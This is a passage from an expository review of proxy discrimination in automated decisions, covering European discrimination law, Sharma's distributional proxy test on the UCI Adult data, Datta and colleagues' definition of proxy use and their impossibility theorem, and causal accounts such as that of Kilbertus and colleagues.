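A model can treat a few people differently because of one revealing value of a variable, even if the variable predicts little about everyone else. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) approaches the question through European law on direct discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse on a protected ground, and the law rarely allows a justification for it. A decision can be directly discriminatory if it relies on a criterion that is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic. The paper distinguishes proxy use from proxy capacity, which is how well someone could recreate the protected attribute from the variable ("capacity" is Tschantz's term).

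UK courts require an exact but one-way correspondence. Everyone the criterion disadvantages must belong to the protected group, but not everyone in the group has to be disadvantaged. In the leading case, a swimming pool gave free entry to people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule disadvantaged only men aged 60 to 64, and it did not matter that other men were unaffected. The EU's Court of Justice accepts a looser link. It held that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous religious, political or philosophical signs can be direct discrimination on grounds of religion, even though some people wear such signs for political reasons. Weerts and colleagues infer that the link must be close to deterministic, but acknowledge that courts have not set a clear threshold.

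Weerts and colleagues illustrate capacity with the UCI Adult dataset, which holds 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. They report mutual information of 0.271 between sex and a person's relationship to the householder. They describe the scale as running from 0 to 1, but the figure matches raw mutual information in natural-log units, which cannot exceed about 0.64 for sex in this dataset. Dividing by H(X,Z), as Datta and colleagues do, gives about 0.15. Neither number indicates a close match, because relationships such as "own child" are almost useless for predicting sex. But of the 19,716 people listed as "husband", all but one are male, and of the 2,331 listed as "wife", all but three are female. A yes-or-no variable for "wife" would have a d of only about 0.07, below the 0.1 in the census experiment, even though almost everyone with that label is female. The value is low because most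 women are not listed as wives, so sex is a poor predictor of the label.

Weerts and colleagues also distinguish simple proxies, which are single variables, from complex proxies, which are sets of variables that work in combination. For example, if a boys' school began admitting girls in a particular year, having attended it is weak evidence of sex once there are many female graduates, but attendance combined with being above a certain age identifies men. Tschantz gives an example in which one variable may have almost no value without the other. The language someone speaks at home is much better evidence that they are an immigrant if the country is also known.

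An auditor who tests variables one at a time will miss such combinations. Weerts and colleagues suggest measuring a set of features much as Ceccon and colleagues measured whole datasets, but with the same type of model as the one being audited. The type matters because some models may be unable to use a proxy that others can. For example, if Z depends on the product of two inputs, a model that can only add weighted inputs will struggle to reconstruct Z, while a decision tree can approximate it better.

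### A test for the most revealing value

Sharma developed the idea that one value is enough into a "distributional proxy test" for single features. It looks for the region of a feature in which the protected group makes up the largest share of people, and it classes the feature as a proxy if that share reaches a threshold T:

max over regions R of P(Z=1 | X in R) ≥ T.

For a category such as country of birth, every value is a region. For a number such as income, the auditor has to divide the range into bins, such as ten with equal numbers of people. The size of the bins affects the result, because a single bin for everyone would only give the group's overall share, while a separate bin for each person would always give a maximum of 1.

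T depends on how common the group is. Sharma measures the strength of evidence with the Bayes factor B, which is how many times more common a region is among members of the group than among other people. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone in the region belongs to the group are B times the odds in the whole population. A fixed cut-off of 95% would require a B of 19 for a group that makes up half the population, 614 for a group that makes up 3%, and only 4.75 for one that makes up 80%. It would therefore be much harder to find proxies for small minorities. Sharma fixes B instead and calculates the threshold from the group's share of the population, π:

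T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

For B = 19 and π = 0.2, T = 3.8 / (0.8 + 3.8) = 0.826.

To compare the test with older measures, Sharma generated artificial datasets of 10,000 records in which 20% of people belong to the group. In one feature, the chance of belonging to the group rises smoothly with the feature's value. In another, group members are concentrated in a "local pocket" near the middle of the range. The third is a yes-or-no feature, and 1% of people have the revealing value. The table shows the results when the true share of group members in the most revealing region is about 0.826. Cramér's V measures association between categories on a scale from 0 to 1.

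| Feature | Sharma's test | AUC | Correlation | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth rise | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Local pocket | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Rare value | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

AUC and correlation barely detect the pocket because they measure a general upward or downward trend, and a pocket in the middle creates hardly any. But Cramér's V detects it easily, so this result counts against measures of trend more than against whole-population measures in general. The rare value is better evidence for Sharma's approach, because all three older measures give it a low score. Sharma's test would not have flagged any of the three features in the table, since its scores for them are all below the threshold of 0.826. The scores appear to be conservative lower estimates, which would explain the shortfall. For both the pocket and the rare value, the score passes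 the threshold when the association is about twice as strong.

On the Adult data, again with B = 19, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for being male and "wife" as a proxy for being female. It also flagged private household service, where 94% of the 242 workers were women. It did not flag being married, which had a Bayes factor of only about 4 for being male, since 89% of married people in the data were men compared with 67% of everyone. Several countries of birth were proxies for race, including Jamaica and Haiti for Black people and China, India and Vietnam for Asian-Pacific Islanders. Mutual information worked badly for these variables. It scored US birth higher than birth in any of the flagged Asian countries, because US birth is evidence against being an Asian-Pacific Islander and applies to about 90% of the dataset.

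The test can flag a value as a proxy for a category even when most people with that value are not in the category. It flagged the Dominican Republic as a proxy for the census category "other race", although only 20% of the 103 people born there were in it. The category covers 0.8% of the dataset, so with B = 19 a share of 13.7% is enough to flag a value. If a lender rejected everyone born in the Dominican Republic, four in five of those rejected would be outside the category. Conversely, a value can predict a common category well without being flagged. No value was a proxy for being white, because 85.5% of the dataset is white and the threshold is therefore 99.1%.

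Weerts and colleagues would not treat country of birth in the same way as "husband". They noticed that everyone in the dataset who was born in Laos was an Asian-Pacific Islander, but doubted that a court would accept the link. There were only 23 such people, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that a country of birth does not by itself justify presuming someone's ethnic origin. "Husband" has an obvious explanation, because a man would have a different label if he were a woman. (Some researchers make a causal link of this kind part of the definition of a proxy.)

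The test can also miss cases that Weerts and colleagues had in mind. One of their examples is a country that forbids same-sex marriage, where almost all gay people are recorded as never married. Suppose that 5% of people there are gay and that 30% of straight people have never married. Then only about 15% of the people who have never married are gay. The Bayes factor is 3.3, so the variable passes the test at B = 19. An auditor who tests only for minorities would miss the problem, but one who also tests for straight people would find it, because almost everyone who is married is straight.

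Sharma's method covers only simple proxies. In the earlier example of a population split evenly by Z, each yes-or-no input matched Z for 80% of people, giving a Bayes factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4. If three such inputs are unrelated within each group, their Bayes factors multiply to 64. Each input would pass the test at B = 19, even though someone with all three has a 98% chance of belonging to the group. An auditor could apply the test to a score computed from many inputs, such as Target's pregnancy score, but would first have to find the score inside the model.

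### Who sets the threshold

Neither d nor B has a natural cut-off. Datta and colleagues regard the choice of ε as another normative judgement, which must balance privacy against the model's usefulness. They suggest that a compliance team can start with the highest scores. Sharma leaves the cut-off for B to the organisation using the test and says it should reflect that organisation's position and expertise. One suggestion is to calculate B for features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, and use these values as reference points. That would make the test consistent with current practice, including any mistakes in it.

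The choice of B can decide whether a variable counts as a proxy. In a second dataset, of Californian incomes, Sharma found that people of "some other race" made up 11.7% of the population but at least 29% of those without a high-school diploma. Sharma used B = 3 there, which puts the threshold at 28%, so education was a proxy. With B = 19, as in the other experiments, the threshold would have been about 72%, and education would have been well below it.

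This is a reason to be cautious about letting lenders choose. Sharma works for Upstart, a US online lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods, which include a way to adjust flagged features so lenders can keep them. The paper discloses all this and notes that it takes a lender's perspective.

Existing practice is looser. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how US lenders check for discrimination. Reviewers ask whether each feature is intuitively related to creditworthiness and whether it is "highly correlated with a prohibited basis", such as race. Many lenders sort variables into red, yellow and green lists. Red variables are barred from models, yellow ones need more analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible relationship to credit.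 The colour reflects both a variable's association with protected information and a judgement about its relevance to credit, so a green variable may still be a good predictor of race.

In the interview study, one interviewee complained that regulators offer "no concrete, crispy, guidance" on tests for disparate impact, which compare outcomes between groups. Sharma instead quotes the complaint as evidence that thresholds for proxies are unclear. Black and colleagues show how much official guidance can matter. A paper from the US consumer finance regulator indicated that lenders could use estimates of race, which gave many companies a way to test for discrimination without collecting data on race.

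When race is estimated, a real proxy can fall below any threshold T. Suppose an estimator gives every member of a group a 90% probability of belonging to it and everyone else a 10% probability. In a region where 95% of people belong to the group, the average estimate will be 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%. Sharma recommends lowering T by the same calculation. This does not work for features that the estimator relies on. For example, a lender that estimates race from addresses cannot use those estimates to test whether zip code is a proxy for race.

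The auditor also has to choose a population. Tschantz imagines a hiring tool with an input that has no association with race worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in the state of Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. The vendor markets the tool worldwide, but most of its users are in Atlanta. Testing every subgroup would avoid the choice, but Tschantz warns that the number of supposed proxies could then become very large.

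### Chance findings

The more features and values an auditor tests, the more will seem to reveal protected information by chance. Suppose a fifth of a lender's applicants belong to a group, and the lender tests employer name, which is unrelated to group membership. If 1,000 small employers have three applicants each, about eight of those employers will have applicants only from the group (0.2³ × 1,000 = 8). Sharma's estimate for employer name would therefore be 100%.

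Sharma guards against this by ignoring values with fewer than 30 records, which removed Laos and Cambodia from the Adult results, and by comparing T with a lower bound that the true share exceeds with 95% probability. Either precaution would rule out the eight employers. But the bound applies to each region separately, so the chance of at least one false alarm still grows with the number of regions.

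Complex proxies make the problem much worse, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Weerts and colleagues propose algorithms that look for promising subgroups instead of trying them all, but warn of a substantial risk that a search will find proxies that exist only in the sample. Datta and colleagues face the same risk when they search a program, since a linear formula with 20 terms contains more than a million possible partial sums. They suggest repeating the search on different parts of the data and keeping only proxies that reappear often enough in the data held back. They also suggest shuffling the data many times to see how high d gets by chance, and requiring stricter evidence the more tests there are. They acknowledge that this shows only that an association is not zero, not that d really exceeds ε, and leave that problem to future work.

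Tschantz warns of "proxy fishing", in which an auditor could call almost any feature a proxy because there are so many ways to measure association. A company would be tempted to do the opposite and choose wide bins, a high B or a measure that overlooks pockets of association, so that it finds no proxies. Publishing these choices before testing would limit both problems. Tschantz thinks auditors should not dismiss weak associations, because a model can often use them to discriminate, but advises starting with the strongest predictors or with features that show other signs of proxy discrimination, such as an effect on the model's output.

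## Using a proxy: the definition and the theorem behind it

A strong association shows that a system could use a variable as a proxy, but not that it does. In Tschantz's example, "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" describes how two variables are related, while "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" describes what a particular model does. Datta and colleagues' definition of proxy use requires both a strong association and an effect on the output. They chose to look inside the program after proving that four reasonable requirements conflict if a definition considers only which outputs a program gives for which inputs.

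### Four retailers

Datta and colleagues develop the idea with four small programs that a shop might use to choose between two advertisements, one for baby products. As in the earlier example, pregnant customers buy vitamins or lotion, and everyone else buys wine or camping gear.

The program with explicit use reads pregnancy status from the shop's pharmacy records and shows the baby advertisement to pregnant customers. The program with inferred use has no access to those records, so it shows the advertisement to anyone who bought vitamins or lotion, and these are the same pregnant customers. The program with no use is the harmless one described earlier, which shows the advertisement to anyone who bought vitamins or camping gear, a choice unrelated to pregnancy.

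The program with masked use also uses whether a customer usually looks at advertisements, which is unrelated to pregnancy. Suppose half of all customers do. The program shows the baby advertisement to customers who usually look at advertisements and bought vitamins or lotion, and to customers who usually don't and bought wine or camping gear. Out of 1,000 customers, it selects 250 who are pregnant and 250 who are not. The customers who are not pregnant will ignore the advertisement, so in practice it reaches only pregnant customers. In their companion paper on discrimination, Datta and colleagues imagine a bank that hides a preference for white customers in the same way, by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing.

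An auditor can detect explicit use by changing only the pregnancy field and checking whether the advertisement changes. The auditor can detect inferred use by comparing the advertisements that pregnant customers and other customers receive. The table shows that neither test can tell the last two programs apart. In the table, association is the score d, from 0 to 1, and the last column gives the chance that a customer's advertisement changes if the auditor replaces that customer's purchase with the purchase of another customer chosen at random.

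| Program | Association of advertisement with pregnancy | Association of purchase with pregnancy | Chance that a new purchase changes the advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | 1 | (not an input) | (not an input) |
| Inferred use | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No use | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Masked use | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A rule against inputs that predict pregnancy would forbid both the harmless program and the masked one, while a rule requiring that pregnant customers get the advertisement as often as other customers would allow both.

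An auditor could detect the masked program from outside by looking only at people who read advertisements. In that group, every pregnant customer gets the baby advertisement and nobody else does. Datta and colleagues say only that telling the two programs apart from outside is "non-trivial", and they mention a tool by Tramèr and colleagues that searches for subgroups with such associations. But the search has to include the right subgroup, which may be hard if the shop uses a less obvious characteristic to balance its numbers.

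Masking can be unintentional. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, describe a predictive policing model that gives members of one race higher risk scores. Someone then equalizes the average scores across races by arbitrarily lowering the scores of some members of that race. The people whose scores stayed the same are no better off, and the adjusted model still contains the original as an intermediate step. Yeom and colleagues note that the US Supreme Court has ruled that equal overall outcomes are not a complete defence against a disparate impact claim.

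Datta and colleagues also looked for the pattern in a real case, *Ricci v. DeStefano*, over promotion exams for 118 firefighters in New Haven. They wrote the city's promotion rule as a decision tree with one branch for lieutenant candidates and another for captain candidates. The two branches were more closely associated with minority status (0.051 and 0.060) than the result of the whole tree was (0.044), but differences this small could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. The case is therefore more useful as an illustration of where to look for masking than as evidence that masking happened.

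### Measuring influence

The simplest definition of influence gives a yes-or-no answer. In a function f(x, y), the input x is influential if there are values x₁, x₂ and y for which

f(x₁, y) ≠ f(x₂, y).

In other words, it must be possible to change the result by changing x and nothing else. Researchers who study information flow in computer systems call this interference. The test is easy to meet, since one combination of values is enough, however rare among real customers.

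In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick proposed measuring how much an input matters by replacing one person's value for it with a randomly chosen person's, while keeping the first person's other inputs the same. In their hypothetical example, a removal company's hiring software knows applicants' gender and how much they can lift, which are correlated. The software approves 20% of women, and this rate does not change when an analyst replaces every woman's gender with a random value. When the analyst does the same with lifting ability, women's hiring rises by 20%. The software therefore does not use gender, even though gender is associated with its decisions.

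The method works because randomly replacing an input breaks its correlation with the others. Comparing only men with women would have made gender appear to matter, because gender predicts lifting ability. Whether a removal company uses gender or lifting ability can also decide a legal case, because the company may be able to defend a test of lifting ability as a business necessity.

The 2017 definition applies the same procedure to a step inside a program. Let p₁ be the step and p₂ the rest of the program, which takes the result of p₁ as an input. Pick two customers, C and C′, independently and at random. The influence of the step is

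ι(p₁, p₂) = Pr[ p₂(C, p₁(C)) ≠ p₂(C, p₁(C′)) ].

This is the chance that the output for C changes if the program uses the other customer's result for that one step and C's own data for everything else.

If a step has a yes-or-no result, and the answer is yes for a share q of customers, its influence can be at most 2q(1 − q). This is the probability that two random customers have different answers, and swapping equal answers cannot change anything. The maximum is 0.5 when q is one half, as in the four programs. If only 2% of shoppers are pregnant, it is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.039, even for a program that advertises to exactly those shoppers and uses no other information. Datta and colleagues' census experiment uses an influence threshold of 0.1, which no such program could reach. An auditor who wants to protect information about a rare condition therefore has to set a much lower threshold or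 compare each step's influence with its maximum.

### Splitting a program in two

A decomposition splits a program p into a step p₁ and a remainder p₂. The remainder has a new variable, U, in place of the step, and substituting p₁ for U must restore p. In the masked program, p₁ can be the test "did this customer buy vitamins or lotion?" Then p₂ is "show the baby advertisement if U is yes and the customer reads advertisements, or if U is no and the customer does not".

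A program has (ε, δ)-proxy use of Z if it has at least one decomposition for which

d(p₁(C), Z) ≥ ε and ι(p₁, p₂) ≥ δ.

The auditor chooses both thresholds. Setting ε = 1 and counting any influence above zero gives the strict version of the definition, in which the step must be a perfect proxy. Both 2017 papers print the quantitative definition with ε applied to the result of the whole program, p, instead of the step, p₁. This must be a slip, because the strict version and the detection algorithm both use p₁. Under the printed wording, the masked program would pass because its output is unrelated to pregnancy.

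With the correct wording, the masked program has proxy use, even though its output has no association with pregnancy. The test for vitamins or lotion is positive for every pregnant customer and nobody else, so it is a perfect proxy for pregnancy, with an association of 1. If the auditor replaces a customer's test result with another random customer's, the result changes half the time. The advertisement changes whenever the result does, because for both readers and non-readers, one result leads to the baby advertisement and the other does not. The influence is therefore 0.5, the highest possible value for a yes-or-no step.

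The step p₁ can also be a single input, which covers explicit use, or the whole program, which covers tests that compare outcomes between groups. Yeom and colleagues show that, for models that predict a number, any difference between two groups' average predictions makes the whole model associated with group membership to some degree. The whole model always has full influence on itself, so an auditor who sets ε low enough will detect every such difference. The repaired policing model has equal average predictions for the two groups but still contains a proxy. Yeom and colleagues conclude that banning proxy use is strictly stronger than requiring equal average outcomes.

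In the harmless program, the strongest candidate is the purchase record, whose influence and association are both 0.5, so any ε above 0.5 separates this program from the masked one. At lower thresholds, a person has to examine the witnesses to tell the two apart. One witness for the masked program makes this easier, because it is a test for buying vitamins or lotion, and the harmless program contains no such test.

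### Four requirements that conflict

It would be simpler to judge a program by its behaviour. Two programs that always give the same output for the same input would then get the same verdict, however their authors had written them. Datta and colleagues proved that this is impossible if a definition of proxy use is also to have four properties:

- Explicit use: if Z is an input and changing it alone can change the output, the program has proxy use of Z.
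- Preprocessing: if a program has proxy use of Z, it still does after someone replaces one of its inputs with a calculation that always gives the same value from the other inputs.
- Dummy: adding or removing an input that never affects the output makes no difference to whether there is proxy use.
- Independence: if the inputs, taken together, are statistically independent of Z, the program does not have proxy use of Z.

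The preprocessing property captures the main idea of proxy use because it treats a program that infers pregnancy from purchases the same as one that reads it from a file. Under the dummy property, a program does not count as using data that it ignores.

The proof uses exclusive-or, written ⊕, which gives 1 if two yes-or-no values differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose half of the shop's customers are pregnant (Z = 1), and the shop tosses a fair coin for each customer and records the result as X. It also keeps a scrambled record of pregnancy, Y = X ⊕ Z, which is correct if the coin shows 0 and reversed if it shows 1. All four rows of this table are equally common.

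| Coin, X | Pregnant, Z | Scrambled record, Y = X ⊕ Z | Y ⊕ Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No single one of X, Y and Z says anything about either of the others, but any two of them determine the third. The contradiction takes five steps:

1. A program reads Y and Z and shows the baby advertisement if they differ, so its output is Y ⊕ Z. Changing Z alone changes the output. By explicit use, the program has proxy use of pregnancy.
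2. The shop adds the coin, X, as an input that the program ignores. By the dummy property, there is still proxy use.
3. The program stops reading Y and calculates it as X ⊕ Z. The value is always the same, so by preprocessing the new program, (X ⊕ Z) ⊕ Z, has proxy use.
4. Applying the same exclusive-or twice cancels it out, so (X ⊕ Z) ⊕ Z is always equal to X. Z no longer affects the output. By the dummy property the shop can remove it, and a program that simply returns the coin toss has proxy use of pregnancy.
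5. The coin is independent of pregnancy, so by the independence property the program does not have proxy use.

The program in the first step works like the masked retailer. It combines pregnancy with an unrelated yes-or-no fact so that the outcome is unrelated to pregnancy. The proof adds a column, the coin, that already contains this outcome. The shop can then treat every customer exactly as before without consulting anything related to pregnancy.

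The contradiction does not depend on the third step, which may look suspicious because the scrambled record it replaces is not itself a proxy for pregnancy. It would remain even if the preprocessing property applied only when a calculation replaces Z. Since Z always equals X ⊕ Y, the program could calculate pregnancy from the coin and the scrambled record. Its output would be Y ⊕ (X ⊕ Y), which is again X, and the last two steps would follow as before.

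Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, reach a similar result by a different route. They start with a common test of bias, which changes an applicant's protected attribute and checks whether the decision changes. They then consider facts that rule out some kinds of applicant. In the German credit data they use, for instance, no woman is single and borrowing to buy a car. A lender could approve "single people who want a car" or "single men who want a car", and the two rules would agree on every real applicant. But the test finds bias only in the second rule, because changing a single man who wants a car to a woman changes the decision, even though no such woman exists in the data. Sonna and Grastien prove that whenever such facts make one variable a proxy for another, two decision processes can be constructed that agree on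 all real people, only one of which is biased by this test.

### What each property protects

No definition that depends only on behaviour can satisfy all four properties, and losing any one of them would be serious.

Without the explicit use requirement, the definition could clear a program that reads a customer's pregnancy from her medical record and acts on it. A milder change would count explicit use only if it leads to different outcomes for pregnant and other customers. That would clear the program in the first step of the proof, perhaps rightly, since its output is only a coin toss. But it would also clear the masked retailer, whose output is equally unrelated to pregnancy.

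Without the preprocessing property, a shop could avoid the restriction by moving a calculation into its program. A program that receives a pregnancy column would have proxy use, while one that computes the same column from purchases might not. Older rules on explicit use have this gap, and Datta and colleagues set out to close it.

Without the dummy property, the verdict on a program can depend on columns that the program never uses. Sonna and Grastien's solution has this weakness. They explain a person's decision by finding a smallest set of facts about that person such that every real person who shares those facts gets the same decision. An explanation is biased if it includes the protected attribute or if the real people it applies to all have the same value of that attribute. The decision process is biased if, for at least one person, every explanation of their decision is biased. In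 the shop, the program Y ⊕ Z is biased by this definition when Y and Z are its only inputs, since every explanation has to include Z. If the shop adds the coin as an unused column, "the coin showed 1" becomes an explanation too. It does not include pregnancy and applies to both pregnant and other customers, so the same program no longer counts as biased.

Under a definition without independence, a coin toss could count as using pregnancy. The person making the normative judgement could dismiss such a finding, but there could be any number of them. Any program could be found to use a protected fact, even if its inputs contained no information about that fact.

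### Judging the program as written

Datta and colleagues keep a version of all four properties by applying them to the text of a program instead of to the function it computes. If someone replaces an input with a calculation, the calculation stays in the text even if another part of the program cancels its effect.

This breaks the proof at the fourth step. The program (X ⊕ Z) ⊕ Z has a decomposition in which U replaces the final Z, leaving (X ⊕ Z) ⊕ U. U is a perfect proxy for pregnancy, and changing it always changes the output, so the program has proxy use with an influence of 0.5. The program X has no such decomposition. The two programs always return the same result, but their texts differ, so the verdict on one does not determine the verdict on the other.

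The strict definition follows entirely from the new versions of explicit use and preprocessing. A program with a proxy among its influential inputs has proxy use, and replacing that input with the calculation that produces it doesn't change this. Any program with proxy use can be built in these two steps, because decomposing the program reverses them. This is a good argument that the definition isn't arbitrary, provided one accepts that a program's text is the right thing to judge.

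A drawback of the definition is that two programs can treat every customer identically and still get different verdicts. Datta and colleagues say that their theory "does not respect semantic equivalence" and that this follows from the theorem. For (X ⊕ Z) ⊕ Z, the result is a false alarm. The program uses pregnancy and then undoes the effect, and a reviewer who sees the witness can decide that no harm has been done.

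The opposite error is worse. The shop could rewrite its masked program as a list of four pairs: vitamins and reader, lotion and reader, wine and non-reader, camping gear and non-reader. A customer gets the baby advertisement if their purchase and reading habit match a pair on the list. Everyone sees the same advertisement as before, but no step in the program groups vitamins with lotion, so it no longer contains a perfect proxy. The strongest remaining candidate is the purchase record, with an association of 0.5 and an influence of 0.5, the same as in the harmless program. At any ε above 0.5, both programs pass, so there is no witness and nobody is asked to judge whether the use is acceptable.

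The companion paper acknowledges that someone can deliberately evade the definition. Datta and colleagues assume that the operator cooperates, which may be reasonable when a company checks its own models but is less so when a regulator checks a reluctant company. Even a cooperative operator's model may be hard to judge, because its form depends on the learning algorithm. A decision tree that splits customers by purchase will contain a step like the one in the masked program. A model that stores an outcome for each combination of inputs will not, though the customers who receive the advertisements have no reason to care which kind of model is used.

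There is still a case for judging the text. People often care how someone reached a decision as well as what it was, and in the removal company's case how it was reached also matters legally. A definition based on the text also gives an auditor a finite list of steps to check and a specific step to show a reviewer. The list depends on the programming language the auditor uses to express the model. Datta and colleagues leave the choice of language open in their general definition and say it reflects how much access the auditor has to the model's internals.

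### Rearranged sums and scattered proxies

Some differences in a program's text are trivial enough to ignore. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If its text is (x₁ + x₂) + x₃, with the weights already included, then read literally, x₁ + x₂ is a step but x₁ + x₃ is not, even though the order of addition makes no difference. Datta and colleagues' software therefore treats all orderings of a sum as the same program and counts any group of terms as a step. It can also treat copies of the same expression as a single step, which is useful because models that combine many decision trees often repeat expressions.

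Yeom and colleagues found that free regrouping is still too limited for linear models, because a proxy may consist of one term and only part of another. For example, let Z be a protected quantity and N an unrelated one, each with variance 1. The model adds two inputs, x₁ = Z + N and x₂ = −2N, so its output is Z − N. Yeom and colleagues measure association by squared correlation and influence by the part's variance divided by the output's.

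| Part of the model | Value | Association with Z | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | Z + N | 0.5 | 1 |
| x₂ | −2N | 0 | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ | Z − N | 0.5 | 1 |
| x₁ + ½x₂ | Z | 1 | 0.5 |

No grouping of whole terms has an association above 0.5, but x₁ plus half of x₂ is exactly Z. Yeom and colleagues therefore count any weighted sum of the terms as a component of the model if each weight is between 0 and 1. The table also shows that influence can exceed 1 by their measure. This happens here because the first input partly cancels the second, so the output varies less than the second input does.

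These weighted components can also reveal weak proxies that act together. One term of a model may be influential but only loosely associated with Z, while another is closely associated with Z but has little influence. Neither term alone meets both thresholds, but a component made of the second term and 70% of the first may.

For linear models, this removes the dependence on how someone writes the sum, since the components depend only on the inputs and their weights, but the theorem still applies. Suppose one column in a dataset always equals X + Z, where X is unrelated to Z. A model that subtracts Z from this column has −Z as a component, which is perfectly associated with Z. A model that takes X directly as input has no such component. Both models return X for everyone in the population, but only the first has proxy use.

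Other kinds of program can still hide a proxy by splitting it across several expressions. Suppose the shop divides its customers into six areas of equal size and writes the masked rule separately for each. It words the purchase test differently in each area, such as "bought vitamins or lotion" in one and "bought neither wine nor camping gear" in another. Each test is a perfect proxy for pregnancy, but it affects only the customers in its own area, so its influence is 0.5 / 6 = 0.083. With δ at 0.1, none of the six counts as proxy use, although together they decide which advertisement every customer sees. The software merges only identical expressions, so it would not combine them.

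Datta and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their method considers one expression at a time, so it misses cases where many different proxies each have a weak influence but together have a strong one. The natural remedy is to let a collection of expressions count as a single proxy. The earlier work on input influence already measures the joint influence of several inputs by redrawing them all at once. Redrawing the shop's six tests together, using one random customer's answers for all of them, again gives an influence of 0.5. However, the right collection is hard to find because six expressions can form 63 collections, and 100 can form more than 10³⁰. Datta and colleagues left the choice between a richer definition and a feasible search to future work, and Yeom and colleagues' solution applies only to linear models.

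## Rival accounts: causes, explanations and intentions

Datta and colleagues treat association and influence as enough for proxy use, whatever the reasons for either. Tschantz gives an example in which this definition seems too broad. A genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin allele is associated with race, and a model that predicts sickle cell anaemia relies on the test. It would be odd to call the test a proxy for race, because it is far more closely related to the disease than race is. The definition may also be too narrow, because it measures influence with a person's other data held fixed and so ignores any effect that one input has on another.

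Several rival accounts make the reasons part of the definition. Three cases show how far apart they are:

- A lender's model uses postcode to predict who will repay a loan. Postcode predicts race, which the lender may not use, but it also predicts income and wealth.
- A school's model uses the hours that students study to predict who will get poor grades. Students who drink heavily tend to study less, and the school has promised not to use information about drinking.
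- A university gives preference to first-generation students, whose parents did not graduate from college. It does so because the preference will bring in more Black and Latino students.

### Causal graphs

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start from a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. For them, a proxy is a variable that the protected attribute affects, directly or through other variables, and that someone has chosen to label as a proxy. They have in mind something observable that is strongly correlated with the attribute but should not affect the prediction, such as a name. A predictor R discriminates by a proxy P if there are two values p and p′ for which

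Pr(R | do(P = p)) ≠ Pr(R | do(P = p′)).

The expression do(P = p) means setting P to p for everyone and letting everything P affects, including any other inputs, change as a result.

Weerts and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that selects software engineers mainly by years of programming experience and gives almost no weight to their degree subject. Students of computing start programming earlier, so the degree affects experience. To put invented numbers on this, suppose half of the applicants are men (Z = 1), and 80% of the men and 20% of the women have a computing degree (P = 1). Years of experience are

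X = 4 + 3Z + 2P,

plus some random variation. The degree adds two years for anyone, and men have three more years for other reasons. A firm that scores applicants by X alone never reads the degree, so as an input the degree has no influence. But giving everyone the degree would raise every score by 2, so the firm discriminates by proxy if the degree carries that label.

To remove the degree's effect on the score, the firm has to start using the degree as an input. If the degree had no effect on experience, the firm could have left it out. With a score of aP + bX, the total effect of the degree is a + 2b, which is zero when a = −2b. The firm can therefore use X − 2P, which passes the causal test even though the degree is now an influential input that matches sex for 80% of applicants. The average gap between men and women falls from 4.2 years to 3. Kilbertus and colleagues allow the remaining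 gap because it does not pass through the proxy.

The firm could not have found the right correction by comparing applicants with and without the degree. The two groups differ by 2 + 3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 3.8 years on average, because most people with the degree are men. This is omitted-variable bias again, and subtracting 3.8 would penalise the degree by 1.8 years.

The causal test can miss a masked proxy because it considers only the overall distribution of results. In the earlier example of the masked retailer, half of the customers would see the baby advertisement whether every purchase was set to vitamins or to wine. Kilbertus and colleagues also define an individual version of the test, which compares results for people whose other features are the same. This version detects the masking because, among customers who read advertisements, the purchase alone determines who sees the baby advertisement.

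All this takes what Kilbertus and colleagues call the benevolent viewpoint, which permits every route from the protected attribute to the prediction except those through a proxy. Their sceptical viewpoint forbids every route except those through a resolving variable, which the attribute affects in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. A non-resolving variable shows "unresolved discrimination" if a chain of arrows reaches it from the attribute without passing through a resolving variable.

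Their example is admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. After adjustment for department, women's rate was slightly higher than men's. If department choice is treated as a resolving variable, the lower overall rate is not evidence of discrimination. Someone who thinks women were steered towards those departments could refuse to treat it that way, and no calculation would settle the disagreement.

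Unresolved discrimination is also harder to remove. Suppose the software firm accepts the effect of the degree but wants to remove men's other three years. It could score applicants by X − 3Z, but only if it knows their sex. Without that information, the only general solution in this linear model is to ignore experience, which also discards the part the firm accepts.

The main objection is that someone has to know the causal graph. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that data alone cannot always reveal unresolved discrimination. They construct two graphs that produce exactly the same data, although only one contains unresolved discrimination. They acknowledge that their framework assumes a valid graph, and they did not test the framework on real data. In the example, both corrections depended on knowing the 2 and the 3, which a real firm would have to estimate or assume.

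Tschantz objects that a proxy need not be an effect of the protected attribute. An employer that wants to avoid staff with high healthcare costs might prefer applicants who are willing to gather shopping carts, an example he takes from Walmart. Good health causes both low healthcare costs and willingness to gather carts, but neither causes the other. Willingness to gather carts would therefore not be a proxy in the causal sense, though it seems an obvious proxy.

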